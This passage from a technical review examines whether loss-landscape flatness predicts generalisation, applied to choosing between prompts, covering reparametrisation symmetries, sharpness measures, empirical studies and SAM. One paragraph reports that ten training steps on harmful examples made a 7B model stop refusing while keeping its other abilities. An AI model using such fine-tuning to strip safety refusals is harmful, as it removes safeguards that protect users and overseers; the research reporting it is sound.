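But two prompts may rely on different weights. Suppose one prompt has loss $(ab-1)^2/2$ and another, which depends on two other weights, has loss $3(cd-1)^2/2$. If all four weights are 1, the largest eigenvalues are 2 and 6, so the first prompt looks flatter. If $a$ then changes to 10 and $b$ to 0.1, the model's answers to both prompts stay the same, but the first prompt now looks sharper, because its sharpness rises to about 100 while the second's stays at 6.

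In language models, the weights in each attention head, one of several parallel parts of an attention layer, can similarly be rescaled without changing the output. Two prompts for the same task presumably use many of the same heads, so their sharpness ranking could reverse only if the heads they don't share differ a lot in scale. Nobody appears to have measured how often this happens. Anyone with access to the weights could check a particular ranking by rescaling some heads and measuring sharpness again.

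Rescaling does not affect textual sharpness, which depends only on the model's outputs, but inputs have a similar problem. Dinh and colleagues point out that a function's sensitivity to its input depends on how one represents the input. If every vector in a soft prompt were ten times as long, with the next layer adjusted to match, a step of 0.1 would have a tenth of the effect.

### Steps in proportion to the weights

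The simplest repair is to let each weight move in proportion to its size. Kwon and colleagues introduced this measure, adaptive sharpness, in 2021:

$$\max_{\|\delta/|\theta|\|\le\rho} L(\theta+\delta)-L(\theta),$$

where the division is separate for each weight. In the example, $a$ becomes $a(1+u)$ and $b$ becomes $b(1+v)$, which multiplies the product by $(1+u)(1+v)$ whatever the value of $a$. The curvature in terms of $u$ and $v$ is 2 at every minimum, so the first prompt stays flatter than the second.

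In *Relative Flatness and Generalization*, Petzka, Kamp and colleagues (2020) instead multiply a layer's curvature by the squared size of its weights. For the weight $a$ in the example, this gives $a^2\times b^2=1$ at every minimum. They also derived a link with generalisation, but it requires the examples to represent the later inputs well. It also requires that small changes to a layer's inputs do not change the right label, as *An accurate flatness measure to estimate the generalization performance of CNN models* (Taleghani, Mohammadi and Marchetti, 2026) explains. The first condition is likely to fail under distribution shift.

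These repairs don't account for all the ways a transformer's weights can change without changing its output. An attention head uses certain pairs of weight matrices only through their product, so you can multiply one of them by any invertible matrix and cancel the effect in the other. In *Hide & Seek*, da Silva, Dangel and Oore (2025) calculate that this makes half the parameters of a typical attention layer redundant. They suspect this redundancy explains why adaptive sharpness gave inconsistent results when Andriushchenko and colleagues (2023) tested it on transformers.

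Adaptive sharpness can change even when the model's output does not. Suppose the two matrices contribute the pairs $(1,0)$ and $(1,0)$, and the model uses only the sum $s=1\times1+0\times0=1$. Rotating both pairs by 45 degrees gives $(0.71,0.71)$ twice and leaves $s$ at 1. With the loss $(s-1)^2/2$, the ordinary curvature stays at 2, but the adaptive curvature falls from 2 to 1, so the repaired measure is less stable than the original in this case. With lists of 64 numbers instead of pairs, a rotation could reduce the adaptive curvature to 1/32.

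da Silva and colleagues treat all equivalent sets of weights as a single point. Their measure, geodesic sharpness, allows only steps that lead away from this set of equivalents, and follows geodesics, which are the counterpart of straight lines in a curved space. They compared it with adaptive sharpness on three groups of networks, using two definitions of length. The table shows the rank correlation (Kendall's $\tau$) between sharpness and the generalisation gap. A positive value means that sharper models tended to have larger gaps.

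| Networks | Adaptive | Geodesic, first definition | Geodesic, second definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 small linear networks | −0.68 | −0.83 | −0.86 |
| 72 CLIP models fine-tuned on ImageNet | −0.41 | −0.71 | −0.70 |
| 35 BERT models fine-tuned on MNLI | 0.06 | 0.28 | 0.38 |

Accounting for the symmetries strengthened the correlation in every group, but the sign differed between groups. For image models the correlation was −0.71, which means that the sharper model had the smaller gap in about 85% of pairs, the opposite of what most people would expect. For BERT, an older language model, the flatter model in a pair had the smaller gap up to 69% of the time, though all the gaps were between about 10 and 11 percentage points. da Silva and colleagues say that the changing sign makes the measure less useful for prediction until someone can explain it. A person choosing between two prompts would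 need to know the sign for that task beforehand.

Some tasks may require sharp solutions. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) gives the example of fitting two standard test functions, Sphere and Rosenbrock. The best solution is flat for Sphere but sharp for Rosenbrock. This is a good reason not to compare sharpness scores across tasks.

Other repairs remove symmetries before measuring flatness. Pittorino, Ferraro and colleagues, in *Deep Networks on Toroids*, do this by converting classifiers to a standard form. Miyagawa (2026), in *Symmetry-quotient Flatness and Generalization*, proved that flatness measured after removing symmetries limits a network's average sensitivity to small changes in its training inputs. The proof assumes squared-error loss and a network that fits every training example exactly, but a prompted language model generally meets neither condition.

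Zhang, Sun and Liu (2026), in *Rényi Sharpness*, divide the Hessian's eigenvalues by their sum and measure how uneven they are. This cancels out the scale of the weights, but only for one layer at a time, and only approximately for GELU, a common alternative to the rectifier in transformers. The division also discards the total curvature. Eigenvalues of 1 and 1 get the same score as eigenvalues of 100 and 100, so the measure can't show which of two prompts has the larger rise in loss.

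### Whether flatness is an artefact

In *Are Flat Minima an Illusion?*, Bennett (2026) goes further and argues that the geometry of the weights "cannot be the cause of anything", because rescaling can increase the Hessian by two orders of magnitude without changing a single prediction. Bennett instead attributes generalisation to "weakness", which is roughly the number of ways to complete the unseen cases that are compatible with what the network has learned. Weakness depends only on the network's behaviour, so a reparametrisation doesn't affect it.

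The best reply to one version of the argument is that a change in the weights' coordinates should also change the definition of distance. Kristiadi, Dangel and Hennig (2023), in *The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization*, worked this out (they use "reparametrisation" only for changes of coordinates). Suppose we record a weight in units ten times as large. Its curvature becomes a hundred times as large, but a step of 0.1 in the new units is a step of 1 in the old ones. If $H$ is the Hessian at a minimum and $G$ the matrix that defines distance, the eigenvalues of

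$$G^{-1}H$$

stay the same, because both matrices grow by a factor of 100. *On the curvature of the loss landscape* (2023) makes a related argument, that a flatness measure belongs to a particular parameter space and doesn't need to be the same in others.

This doesn't cover the case of $a=10$ and $b=0.1$, where the coordinates stay the same and the network moves to a different point. Kristiadi and colleagues leave such symmetries for later work. Their formula also works for any starting definition of distance, so it doesn't determine which one to use. A natural choice is to measure a step by how much it changes the model's predictions. This is the Fisher metric, and *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026) builds its measure on it. But in large networks many steps change no predictions and so have zero length, which means $G$ has no inverse. Practitioners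 usually add a small constant to $G$, and the result then depends partly on that constant.

Bennett's argument is convincing against the raw Hessian as a cause, but less so against sharpness as a warning sign. Although deliberate rescaling can artificially change a sharpness measurement, sharpness can still be informative. That depends on the networks or prompts people actually compare, and nobody has deliberately rescaled most of these.

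Bennett's own experiment partly supports this reply. Across 100 networks with the same architecture, trained the same way on MNIST's handwritten digits, generalisation had a correlation of 0.374 with weakness and −0.226 with sharpness. Taken at face value, sharper networks tended to generalise worse, as the flatness hypothesis predicts, although weakness was the better predictor. Bennett also reports that an advantage linked to batch size shrank from 1.6% with 2,000 training examples to 0.02% with 60,000, and argues that a real cause would not depend on the amount of data. But with enough data, most sensible ways of training reach similar accuracy, so the effect of a real cause could shrink too.

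### A shortcut that changes with the bookkeeping

A measure can be sound in theory while the version that people compute is not. To avoid computing the Hessian, researchers often replace relative flatness with an upper bound for the model's last layer. For one example it is

$$\|W\|^2\,\|h\|^2\sum_j p_j(1-p_j),$$

where $W$ contains the last layer's weights, $h$ is the vector that enters it, and $p_j$ is the probability of answer $j$. Opazo (2026), in *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function*, showed that this number can change without any change in the model's predictions. The probabilities depend only on differences between the answers' scores, so adding the same vector to every answer's weights has no effect on them. If two answers have weights of 1 and −1, then $\|W\|^2=2$. Adding 10 to both gives 11 and 9, and $\|W\|^2=202$.

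The exact version of relative flatness doesn't have this problem, and subtracting the average of the answers' weights removes it from the shortcut. In practice the distortion may also be small. Opazo found that in five image classifiers the shortcut was initially 10% to 12% higher than its corrected value, and that the excess shrank gradually during training. The problem is more serious for someone who trains a model to lower the shortcut value. In 45 pairs of models with equal predictions, one model in each pair had its shortcut value inflated a hundredfold, and the two models' predictions differed after a single training step.

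The factor $\|W\|^2$ is the same for all prompts on one model, so it can't affect their order. The order depends on the size of $h$ and a sum that depends only on the probabilities. Many language models normalise $h$ before the last layer, so its size varies little. For these models, ranking prompts by this shortcut would mostly mean ranking them by confidence.

Opazo found a second problem, which is that the shortcut can leave out slopes that matter. *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness* (Walter, Adilova and colleagues, 2026) used the shortcut to calculate how far an input can move before the loss rises by a given amount. The formula omits the slope because the average loss has no slope at a minimum, but individual examples can still have slopes that cancel in the average. In Opazo's counterexample, the loss rises by more than 210 times what the formula allows. In trained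 image classifiers, when the vector $h$ moved by a thousandth of its length in the worst direction, the slope typically had about ten times the effect of the curvature term. Prompted models generally aren't at a minimum even on average, so a score based only on curvature may leave out most of their sensitivity.

### Confidence that looks like flatness

None of the repairs for rescaling removes the effect of confidence. Suppose a model with one weight $w$ gives the right answer a probability of $1/(1+e^{-cw})$, so that its loss is $\ln(1+e^{-cw})$. The constant $c$ determines how confident the model is, but the predicted label depends only on whether $w$ is positive. With $p$ for the probability of the right answer, the curvature is

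$$c^2\,p(1-p).$$

At $w=2$, raising $c$ from 1 to 5 leaves the predicted label unchanged, but it raises the probability from 88% to 99.995% and cuts the curvature about ninetyfold, from 0.105 to 0.0011. The table shows the effect at this and two other values of $w$.

| Case | $c$ | Loss | Size of slope | Curvature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly right ($w=2$) | 1 | 0.127 | 0.119 | 0.105 |
| Clearly right ($w=2$) | 5 | 0.00005 | 0.0002 | 0.0011 |
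| Narrowly right ($w=0.2$) | 1 | 0.598 | 0.450 | 0.248 |
| Narrowly right ($w=0.2$) | 5 | 0.313 | 1.34 | 4.92 |
| Clearly wrong ($w=-2$) | 1 | 2.13 | 0.881 | 0.105 |
| Clearly wrong ($w=-2$) | 5 | 10.0 | 5.00 | 0.0011 |

Greater confidence reduces the curvature for clear cases but raises it about twentyfold for the borderline one. A prompt that makes the model more confident can therefore look flatter or sharper depending on how many borderline examples there are, even if it changes no labels.

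The last row is more worrying because a confidently wrong answer has exactly the same curvature as a confidently right one. Walter and colleagues report large flat regions in which a real model is confidently wrong. The slope distinguishes the two cases in the table, but computing it requires the right labels. A label-free score such as pFlat can't distinguish them.

The same term appears in large networks. Taleghani and colleagues showed that in the last layer of a common type of image classifier, the Hessian's eigenvalues for one example sum to exactly $\|h\|^2\sum_j p_j(1-p_j)$. With two possible answers, raising the model's confidence from 90% to 99% reduces the sum over $j$ from 0.18 to about 0.02. *Do Flatter Minima Drive Better Generalization?* (2026) notes that relative flatness also changes with confidence. Methods that remove symmetries can't correct for this, because changing the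 confidence changes the model's output.

Counting changed labels avoids the problem. In the one-weight model, noise changes the label only if it pushes $w$ below zero, and the chance of this doesn't depend on $c$. But the count is coarse, since it stays at zero until the noise is large enough to change an answer.

### Random steps and the worst step

Near a minimum, the rise in loss along the worst direction depends on the Hessian's largest eigenvalue, while the average rise under random noise depends on the sum of all the eigenvalues. These two measures can therefore rank two prompts in opposite orders. Suppose one prompt's Hessian has a single eigenvalue of 100 and the other's has 1,000 eigenvalues of 1, with all other eigenvalues zero. The first prompt is then 100 times as sharp as the second in the worst direction, but the second is ten times as sharp as the first under random noise.

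The two tests will probably give very different results, because few directions have much curvature. Granziol (2020) proved in *Flatness is a False Friend* that the number of non-zero eigenvalues has an upper limit. This limit grows with the number of neurons times the number of classes, a product that is often a small fraction of the number of weights.

*Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* compares the two kinds of step in language models with seven or eight billion weights, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. The tests covered general knowledge, mathematics, programming and refusal of harmful requests. Along random directions, scores stayed level up to a certain distance and then collapsed. For Qwen2.5-7B on the test of harmful requests, the paper shows with 99% confidence that more than 90% of random directions leave the score unchanged at a noise level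 of 0.01 per weight. Across all the weights, that noise amounts to a step of length greater than 800.

Along the worst direction there was no level region, and every ability of every model had collapsed at the smallest distance compared. A worst-case test at that distance would be useless for comparing prompts, because all of them would fail. Random noise inside the basin would also reveal little, because almost no prompts would fail. A worst-case test therefore needs much smaller steps, and a random one may need a finer score than right or wrong.

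The basins appear mainly when the score only records whether each answer is right. When the score depends on the probability of the right answer, the landscape is smooth. For example, if noise lowers that probability from 90% to 60%, the answer is still right but the loss rises from 0.11 to 0.51. Right-or-wrong scoring doesn't fully explain the basins, since the models often worded their answers differently inside the basin and still reached the right result. But a constant score doesn't mean that noise leaves the model's behaviour unchanged.

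The changes people actually make to a model fall between random noise and the worst direction. For Qwen2.5-7B, the direction of the developers' own further training looked much like a random one. Fine-tuning on Alpaca, a set of instructions unlike the original training data, gave a narrower basin. Ten steps of training on harmful examples moved the model in a direction along which it quickly stopped refusing but kept its other abilities. Rewording a prompt also corresponds to a particular, structured change of weights, so random noise may underestimate its effect and the worst direction may greatly exaggerate it.

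## Whether sharpness predicts errors on new inputs

Even an imperfect measure of sharpness would be useful if models that scored as sharp did worse on new inputs. Researchers test this by training many networks, measuring the sharpness of each, and comparing it with the network's errors on new examples. These networks have different weights, whereas two prompts on one model share the same weights, so the results apply to prompts only by analogy. Still, these studies are much larger tests of the general idea than the pFlat experiment.

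### Small networks trained from scratch

Each training step updates the weights using a batch of examples. Practitioners had noticed that networks trained with large batches often did worse on new data, even when their training loss was just as low. In *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*, Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues (2016) examined whether the shape of the minima explained this. They trained six networks with batches of 256 examples, and again with batches containing a tenth of the training data. Their sharpness score is the largest rise in loss that a short search could find in a small box around the trained weights, as a percentage of one plus the original loss. The table shows averages over five runs.

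| Data and network | Accuracy, small batches | Accuracy, large batches | Sharpness, small batches | Sharpness, large batches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 98.0% | 97.8% | 1.2 | 205 |
| TIMIT (speech) | 64.0% | 59.5% | 1.4 | 311 |
| CIFAR-10, shallow network | 80.0% | 77.3% | 28.6 | 707 |
| CIFAR-10, deep network | 89.2% | 87.3% | 8.7 | 925 |
| CIFAR-100, shallow network | 49.6% | 46.5% | 29.9 | 259 |
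| CIFAR-100, deep network | 63.1% | 57.8% | 12.8 | 422 |

The large-batch networks were sharper and less accurate in all six cases. But a larger difference in sharpness did not reliably come with a larger difference in accuracy. On MNIST, sharpness rose about 170-fold and accuracy fell by 0.2 points, while for the shallow network on CIFAR-100, sharpness rose only ninefold and accuracy fell by 3.1 points.

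The two groups also differed in other ways. Larger batches mean fewer updates in each pass through the data. The survey *Large-Scale Deep Learning Optimizations* (2021) describes later work that traced the loss of accuracy to the smaller number of updates and removed it by adjusting that number. *Train longer, generalize better* (2017) mentions that small batches also move the weights farther from their starting point. Keskar and colleagues also tried a range of batch sizes on two of the networks, and accuracy dropped sharply once the batches exceeded a certain size. But changing the batch size changes sharpness, the number of updates and the distance the weights move all at once, so neither comparison can show whether sharpness affects accuracy or merely accompanies something that does.

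Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, varied seven training settings instead of one. Using three values for each setting gave 2,187 networks for CIFAR-10, and repeats and a second dataset brought the total to more than 10,000. They stopped training each network at about the same loss, because differences in training loss would otherwise have helped to predict the generalisation gap. They then compared the gap with more than 40 measures.

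The strongest sharpness measure listed is based on the worst-case change to the weights and accounts for their size. Its rank correlation with the gap was 0.48, so the sharper network had the larger gap in about 74% of pairs. A similar measure based on random noise, which is closer to pFlat, reached 0.37.

The correlations behind these averages varied widely between settings. The strongest measure had a correlation of 0.82 among networks that differed only in depth, but only 0.15 among those that differed only in dropout, a method that randomly switches off units during training. A version that ignored the size of the weights had a correlation of −0.36 in the dropout comparison, meaning that sharper networks tended to have smaller gaps.

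Jiang and colleagues also calculated that a measure which reflected only a network's depth, and was otherwise random, would reach an overall correlation of 0.36, so a correlation of this size can come from detecting a single training setting. When they controlled for up to two settings at a time, knowing which of two networks was sharper removed as little as 5% of the uncertainty about which had the larger gap, roughly as much as a prediction that is right 64% of the time.

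Averages are also of limited help to someone making a particular choice. Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (*In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, 2020) therefore looked for each measure's worst failures. They compared settings that differed in one respect, such as three layers versus four, and trained ten networks with each. They ignored comparisons where the difference in error was within the noise, which left only 328 of 4,000 comparisons of network width.

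Each of the 24 measures tested in the later study made the wrong prediction every time in at least one comparison. For example, a flatness measure based on noise worked well when networks went from three layers to four but failed completely when they went from four to five. Flatness measures still did well on average, as the earlier study by Jiang and colleagues had found. But no measure did much better than chance at predicting the effect of depth on CIFAR-10, where the earlier study had found its strongest correlations. Most of the networks in the earlier study used dropout and those in the later study did not, so how well sharpness predicts errors may depend on apparently minor details of training.

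*Position* describes another failure of a noise-based measure. With the same type of network and training settings, the measure had nearly the same value for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a set of clothing images, although the networks made far more errors on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST. A low score on a task therefore doesn't mean the network will make few errors on it.

### Pretrained models and unfamiliar inputs

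All these networks were small, and their new examples came from the same source as the training data. In *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023) tested larger models, including pretrained ones, and also tested under distribution shift. They looked for either a strong pattern, in which sharpness and error correlate across all models, or a weaker one, in which the flattest models do well but some sharp ones may too.

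They concentrated on adaptive sharpness, which lets each weight move in proportion to its size, and searched for the worst change to the weights on groups of 256 training examples. They repeated the measurements after dividing each output by its spread, which removes the effect of a model's overall confidence. They compared only models with the same architecture and training data. In the table, a negative correlation means the sharper models made fewer errors.

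| Models | New inputs of the same kind | Distribution shift |
|---|---|---|
| 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet | Near zero or negative | Near zero or negative |
| 72 CLIP models fine-tuned on ImageNet | No useful relationship | Consistently negative |
| 50 BERT models fine-tuned on MNLI | At most 0.04 | At most 0.04 |
| 200 convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 | 0.30 or −0.36, depending on the version | No clear trend |
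| 200 vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10 | As low as −0.68 | No clear trend |

Neither pattern held in any of these groups. Among the vision transformers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, error rates ranged from 21.8% to 37.2%, so there were differences to predict. Without the correction for confidence, the flattest models tended to have the highest error rates.

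Andriushchenko and colleagues tested the original CLIP model and 71 versions fine-tuned with different settings on artistic renditions of objects, sketches and unusually difficult photographs. The flatter models did worse on all three, reversing the usual expectation that flatter models make fewer errors on new inputs. The likely reason is the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. A high learning rate tends to lead to flatter minima, but in fine-tuning it also overwrites more of what CLIP learned from its much larger original dataset, which apparently made these models worse at unfamiliar images.

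Andriushchenko and colleagues suspect that sharpness mainly reflects the learning rate. If so, whether sharper networks make more or fewer errors on new inputs depends on whether a high learning rate helps or harms generalisation. When a network learns from scratch, it has no pretrained features to damage, and a high learning rate often helps. Sharper networks would then make more errors, as expected.

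The BERT experiment is the closest of these comparisons to a choice between two tied prompts. Its 50 models differed only in the random seed used for fine-tuning, and had almost the same accuracy on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. Their accuracy varied greatly on HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to expose shortcuts. For example, a model that relies on shared words might wrongly label "The lawyer advised the judge" as following from "The judge advised the lawyer". On one part of HANS, accuracy ranged from 5% to 55%. Sharpness essentially did not predict which models would fail.

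That makes sense if the shortcut seldom gives wrong answers on the training data. The researchers measured sharpness on MNLI examples, where a model that relies on shared words may be both accurate and stable. Measuring sharpness would also fail to detect the prompt that makes a model always return the last number in an arithmetic problem.

The CIFAR-10 networks allowed a more controlled test because all of them had at most 1% training error. Among convolutional networks trained with the same kinds of image alteration, sharper ones did clearly worse. Across groups trained with different alterations, the relationship disappeared or reversed. If prompts behave similarly, a sharpness score might be useful for comparing two short instructions but misleading for comparing an instruction with a prompt full of worked examples.

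Andriushchenko and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to doubt that one measure could work everywhere. They analysed a simple network that multiplies each input by a coefficient and adds the results. With suitable scaling, its sharpness under random noise is the sum of the coefficients' sizes, and its sharpness in the worst direction is the size of the largest coefficient. Suppose two solutions fit the training data equally well, one with coefficients of 2, 0, 0 and 0 and the other with four coefficients of 1. The first is flatter under random noise (2 compared with 4), but the second is flatter in the worst direction (1 compared with 2). The first is likely to generalise better if only one input matters, and the second if all four do. Choosing a suitable sharpness measure therefore requires knowing something about the right answer beforehand.

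### Language models with the same loss

*Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2022) found that among language models with the same pretraining loss, flatter ones did better on later tasks, as the flatness hypothesis predicts. Liu and colleagues used simplified datasets on which they could train models to the lowest possible pretraining loss. They obtained different models with this loss by continuing to train after the loss had stopped falling, by making the models larger, and by changing the training algorithm. They also proved that the noise from small batches favours flatter minima in language models.

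This is the most direct support for the equal-loss claim in language models, since the pretraining loss could not explain the differences. But the datasets were artificial, and each way of producing a flatter model also changed something else. A larger model, for instance, might transfer better because of its size.

### Sharpness in a model with seven billion weights

The usual measures are hard to apply to large language models. Finding the Hessian's largest eigenvalue can take hundreds of steps, and some of the software that makes training fast can't compute second derivatives. Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics*, use the next training update instead. They find the smallest learning rate $\eta_c$ at which that update would raise the loss instead of lowering it, and define critical sharpness as

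$$\lambda_c = \frac{2}{\eta_c}.$$

Critical sharpness is $2/\eta_c$, where $\eta_c$ is the learning rate above which a step raises the loss. The 2 makes it equal to ordinary curvature in the simplest case, a single weight $w$ with loss $hw^2/2$. The slope is $hw$, so a step with learning rate $\eta$ moves the weight from $w$ to $(1-\eta h)w$. The loss rises if the new weight is farther from zero than the old one, which happens when $\eta$ exceeds $2/h$. Critical sharpness is then exactly the curvature, $h$. To find $\eta_c$ in practice, one doubles or halves the learning rate until the loss after the step crosses its starting value, then narrows the interval. This usually takes five or six evaluations of the loss.

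With many weights and ordinary gradient descent, critical sharpness is approximately a weighted average of the Hessian's eigenvalues. Each eigenvalue counts in proportion to the square of the slope in its direction. If the eigenvalues are 100 and 1 and the slopes in their directions are 1 and 10, the average is

$$\frac{1^2\times100+10^2\times1}{1^2+10^2}\approx 2.$$

So critical sharpness can be low even if the loss is very sharp in a direction that training is hardly using.

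Kalra and colleagues measured critical sharpness in saved versions of OLMo-2 7B, an open language model with seven billion weights. Critical sharpness fell rapidly early in training, then rose throughout the rest of pretraining, which covered four trillion tokens, and through a further stage on 50 billion tokens of more selective text. A language model generally gets better at predicting text over the same period, so its later versions are both sharper and better at prediction than most of the earlier ones.

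The extra sharpness didn't necessarily help. Training is stable only while sharpness stays below roughly $2/\eta$, where $\eta$ is the current learning rate, and sharpness tends to rise until it reaches that limit. OLMo-2's developers lowered the learning rate steadily after a short initial period, which raised the limit, and Kalra and colleagues had expected sharpness to rise with it. As with the CLIP models, the measured sharpness may reflect the learning rate more than the quality of the model.

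They also used the method to measure how far an update for one task can move a model before it gets worse at another. To compute relative critical sharpness, they take the direction of an update from one loss, such as the loss on mathematics, and find the learning rate at which this update starts to raise a second loss, such as the loss on the original web text. Above that rate, training leaves the "pretrained basin", the region where the original loss remains low.

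Kalra and colleagues then trained OLMo-2 on one billion tokens with different mixtures of web text and mathematics. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, was generally highest outside the basin, with little web text and a high learning rate. Accuracy on MMLU, which contains multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, was highest inside the basin. The best compromise was about 60% web text, close to the 70% that the sharpness measurements had suggested before this training.

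The result concerns how far a model moves, not whether flatter models generalise better. But it shows that low loss on the original data is worth preserving for some tasks and giving up for others. The method works with any pair of losses, so one could also use it to estimate how much fine-tuning a model can undergo before a particular prompt becomes less effective. Kalra and colleagues applied it only to mixtures of training data.

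### A flatness score among 24 features

*TuneAhead* tests a noise-based flatness score as one of 24 features for predicting how well a model will do after fine-tuning. Fourteen of the features describe the dataset, such as its size and share of duplicates. The other ten come from a trial run of 100 training steps. The main experiment used more than 1,300 fine-tuning runs of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and predicted accuracy on MMLU. The fine-tuning data consisted of general instructions and responses, so the forecast had to carry over to a different kind of task.

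| Features used | Typical error on MMLU (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Dataset features only | 3.50 |
| Trial-run features only, including flatness | 3.38 |
| How fast the loss fell in the trial run | 3.33 |
| All 24 features | 1.47 |

*TuneAhead* ranks flatness and the stability of the loss as the two most influential features. It uses SHAP, a method that divides each prediction among the features that produced it. But a feature can receive a large share even if others contain much of the same information, so the ranking doesn't show how much worse the predictions would be without flatness.

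No published comparison removes flatness alone, but other results set rough limits on its contribution. Adding all ten trial-run features, including flatness, to the dataset features reduced the error by about 2 points, so flatness presumably accounts for less than that. *TuneAhead* discarded any feature whose removal would raise the error by no more than 0.01 points. It kept flatness, so removing flatness presumably raises the error by at least about that much. Flatness could therefore have contributed much of the 2-point reduction or almost none of it.

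In the third row of the table, a forecast based only on how fast the loss fell did as well as one that used all ten trial-run features, which is a reason to expect flatness to contribute little. The same was true for TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, with errors of 3.45 and 3.60 points. On a summarisation task, however, the ten features were clearly better, with an error of 3.74 points compared with 5.10. Flatness may have contributed to that improvement, but so may any of the other features.

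The selection procedure also kept only features that affected the forecast in the expected direction. If sharper runs had led to better results, as they did for CLIP under distribution shift, the procedure would have dropped the flatness score. The reported values are hard to interpret. Under the formula, a smaller value means a flatter minimum, but in one of the paper's examples, 0.408 counts as poor because successful runs cluster around 0.6. The example probably uses a reversed scale.

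Predicting these runs was also easier than choosing between similar prompts. The errors and the share of variance explained imply that the final scores had a standard deviation of about 17 points. A feature could be very useful for identifying fine-tuning runs that ruin a model but still fail to distinguish two prompts whose accuracies differ by four points.

### Sharper minima from more data

In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025) compared networks trained on different amounts of data, from as few as 60 MNIST images to all 60,000, and measured each network's sharpness on the same 60 images. They moved the weights in 500 random directions and recorded how far the weights could move before the loss exceeded a threshold, usually 0.1. From these distances they estimated the volume of the surrounding low-loss region, so a larger volume means a flatter minimum.

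The networks trained on 60 images were much flatter, but they classified only about 68% of new images correctly, compared with about 98% for those trained on all the data. Both groups fitted the 60 images, so choosing the flatter network would have meant choosing the worse one. Fan and colleagues found the same pattern on CIFAR-10, and it persisted when they trained with SAM.

Their explanation is that training tends to end up in one of the largest low-loss regions, and with few examples, the largest regions belong to crude solutions. More examples shrink those regions, because the crude solutions get the new examples wrong. The largest region left may then belong to a better solution, even if that region was relatively small before.

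But networks also became sharper when Fan and colleagues added wrongly labelled images to the training data, and these networks did worse on new images. When the training data was fixed and correctly labelled, networks made flatter by SAM or by smaller batches usually did better. Learning more about the task and memorising wrong labels can both make a network sharper, so the sharpness score alone can't show which has happened.

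The equal-loss claim also failed in an experiment with fixed data. Fan and colleagues trained a small network on a third of the possible sums in arithmetic modulo 97, where numbers wrap around like hours on a clock. Extending training from 500 to 5,000 passes hardly changed the training loss, but the network became much more accurate on the remaining sums as its minimum became sharper. Earlier research suggests that such networks eventually replace memorised answers with a simple rule based on the cyclic pattern. Liu and colleagues had also continued training at a constant loss, but their models became flatter as they improved.

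Fan and colleagues did not study language models or prompts. If their finding carries over, a prompt refined on 1,000 comments could be sharper than one refined on 20 and still be the better choice. Sharpness comparisons would then be safest between prompts refined on the same amount of data.

### The results by claim

The next table sorts the findings by the three versions of the claim that flat prompts generalise better, applied here to whole models.

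| Claim | New inputs of the same kind | Distribution shift |
|---|---|---|
| At equal loss, the flatter model does better | Usually true of small networks trained on the same data; false for modular arithmetic and for networks trained on different amounts of data | True of Liu and colleagues' language models; no relationship for BERT |
| Sharpness predicts the generalisation gap or the error | A moderate average correlation in Jiang and colleagues' networks, with reversals in particular comparisons; little or no relationship in larger models | Reversed for CLIP; possibly useful in *TuneAhead* alongside other features |
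| Making a model flatter reduces the gap | Fan and colleagues' results with SAM are consistent with it | No direct test in these studies |

Most of the favourable evidence is in the middle column and comes from small networks that differed in only a few training settings. Under distribution shift, where a warning would be most valuable, the clearest relationship is the opposite of the expected one, with greater sharpness going with fewer errors. The main exception is Liu and colleagues' result, but they studied models whose pretraining loss was as low as it could be. A prompted model is rarely at a minimum of the prompt's loss, so their result may not carry over.

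## Whether making a model flatter improves generalisation

Researchers can test whether flatness itself helps by changing the training method to favour flat solutions, keeping the rest the same, and comparing the resulting models on new inputs. This is a better test than correlating sharpness with error, which can't show whether flatness is the cause. Most researchers run it with sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which Foret and colleagues introduced in 2020.

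### The two steps of SAM

Ordinary training computes the slope of the loss at the current weights and takes a step downhill. SAM first takes a trial step of length $\rho$ in the steepest uphill direction and computes the slope there. It then goes back to the original weights and uses that slope for its downhill step:

$$\epsilon = \rho\,\frac{\nabla L(\theta)}{\|\nabla L(\theta)\|}, \qquad \theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta+\epsilon),$$

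where $\eta$ is the learning rate. Each update needs two slope computations instead of one, which roughly doubles the cost.

Under the approximation behind pFlat, the loss at the uphill point is about $L + \rho\|\nabla L\|$, so SAM lowers both the loss and its steepness, $\|\nabla L\|$. The earlier network, which multiplies its input by $b$ and then by $a$, has loss $(ab-1)^2/2$. When $ab = 1.1$, the steepness is 0.15 at $a=1$, $b=1.1$ and 1.0 at $a=10$, $b=0.11$. The steepness penalty is therefore almost seven times as large for the second, unbalanced network, and SAM tends to push it towards balance.

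But balancing the two weights changes none of the network's answers, so it cannot improve generalisation. SAM can help only if it also changes what the network computes. Any improvement might then come from that change rather than from the flatness, so even an experiment with SAM doesn't completely isolate the effect of flatness.

SAM's early successes were mostly in image recognition, where it clearly improved accuracy on new images. The best-known early result for language came from Bahri and colleagues, who reported in 2022 that SAM helped when fine-tuning pretrained models.

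### Flat solutions that only memorise

Wen, Li and Ma (2023), in *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, asked whether the flattest networks that fit the training data always generalise. Their inputs were lists of 1s and −1s, and the right answer was the product of the first two numbers. They measured sharpness by the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues, and compared four kinds of small network:

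| Network | All of the flattest solutions generalise | SAM found a solution that generalises |
|---|---|---|
| No biases | Yes | Yes |
| Biases | No | No |
| Simplified batch normalisation | Yes | Yes |
| Simplified layer normalisation | No | Yes |

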